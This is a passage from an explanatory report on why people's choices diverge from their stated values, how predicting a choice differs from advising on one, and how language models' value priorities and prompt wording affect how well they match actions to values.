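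People are also inconsistent, which limits how well any rule can predict their choices. When participants saw the same question again with the options in a different order, they gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. If a person chooses their favourite option with probability *p*, they choose it both times with probability *p*². That can't exceed 0.694, so *p* is at most about 0.83, and even the best possible rule would get at least about one answer in six wrong.

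The situation can also pull people away from their general priorities. Skimina and colleagues explain that someone who values benevolence is especially sensitive to situations that call for it, but doesn't act on it all the time. *Perceived significant others' values* describes the link between values and reported behaviour as "far from stable", because it changes with the immediate situation and the wider culture. Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?* summarises a meta-analysis that found that context similarly affects the link between values and attitudes.

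A gap caused by the situation may be a fault in the score table rather than in the person. If someone takes the job because they can't pay next month's rent, the scores left out what declining would do to their security, and the choice doesn't betray benevolence.

A person shows weakness of will when they think one action is best and knowingly do another. For example, they might decide to stay with their parent, then accept the job when the employer flatters them. Detecting this requires asking for their judgement before they act. Weakness of will probably doesn't explain the gap in ValAct-15K, because participants only chose between written answers to other people's problems and faced no temptation.

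Finally, the researcher may have assumed the wrong rule. The weighted sum ranks taking the job (A) first, so a person who asks for a later start (C) appears to ignore their own values. But if they chose C because they refuse to let their parent down as badly as A would, they are applying a floor and following their values exactly. A gap between the predicted and actual choice therefore shows a failure to act on values only if the researcher has good evidence that the person uses the rule behind the prediction.

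Each explanation suggests a different check:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Poor measurement | Repeat the value questions and the choice |
| The situation | Ask what else affected the decision and correct the scores |
| Weakness of will | Ask which action the person thought best before they chose |
| Wrong rule | Offer choices on which the rules disagree |

### Predicting a choice and advising on one

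A system that predicts choices can use anything that improves its accuracy, including habits, social pressure and past mistakes, but one that advises people should help them choose well by their own values, which may mean recommending something they would not otherwise do.

Suppose someone ranks benevolence low but would stay with their parent because their relatives expect it. A predictor should count those expectations, but an adviser should count them only as far as they affect things the person cares about, such as getting on with the family.

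Past choices also play different roles. A predictor can rely on them, while an adviser should first ask whether the person stands by them.

Most of the evidence in this section is about predicting choices. The voting study, the money experiment and Feather's scenarios show how strongly people's values correlate with their choices, but not whether they chose well. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's tests are more relevant to giving advice, because they measure whether a recommendation expresses the user's values. However, a recommendation can express someone's values clearly and still balance them in a way the person would reject.

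To test advice directly, researchers could give each person recommendations from several rules, based on the same profile and score table, and explain what each recommendation would sacrifice. The person would choose the one that best fits their values, then choose again a few weeks later. If they chose the same rule's recommendation both times, that would be better evidence for the rule than a match with what they happened to do. Researchers would still have to distinguish a change of mind from the regret that can follow even a good choice.

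According to *Values psychological perspectives* (2015), values are unlikely to influence behaviour if they don't come to mind. A system that shows people their priorities next to the options may therefore increase the match between values and choices that it is meant to measure. This could help a person who wants a reminder, but it makes the system's accuracy a poor guide to how people choose without it.

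How well a language model matches actions to values depends partly on the wording of its instructions. Huang and colleagues told four models either to pick the action that best reflected a given value or to act as a person who held that value. The models picked the intended action 88.7% of the time on average under the first instruction and less often under the second. Gemini's accuracy fell by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% for achievement. When a model is used for advice, asking it which action fits a value is therefore probably safer than asking it to play the user.

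Models also have value priorities of their own. *What's the most important value?* (Liu, Liu and Yu, 2025) tested seven models on 1,613 social scenarios and found that they tended to favour universalism and benevolence over power and hedonism. In ValAct-15K, the choices of any two of the ten models correlated at 0.99 or higher. If a builder leaves the trade-off to such a model, its answer may closely match the average person's and still be wrong for a user with unusual priorities.
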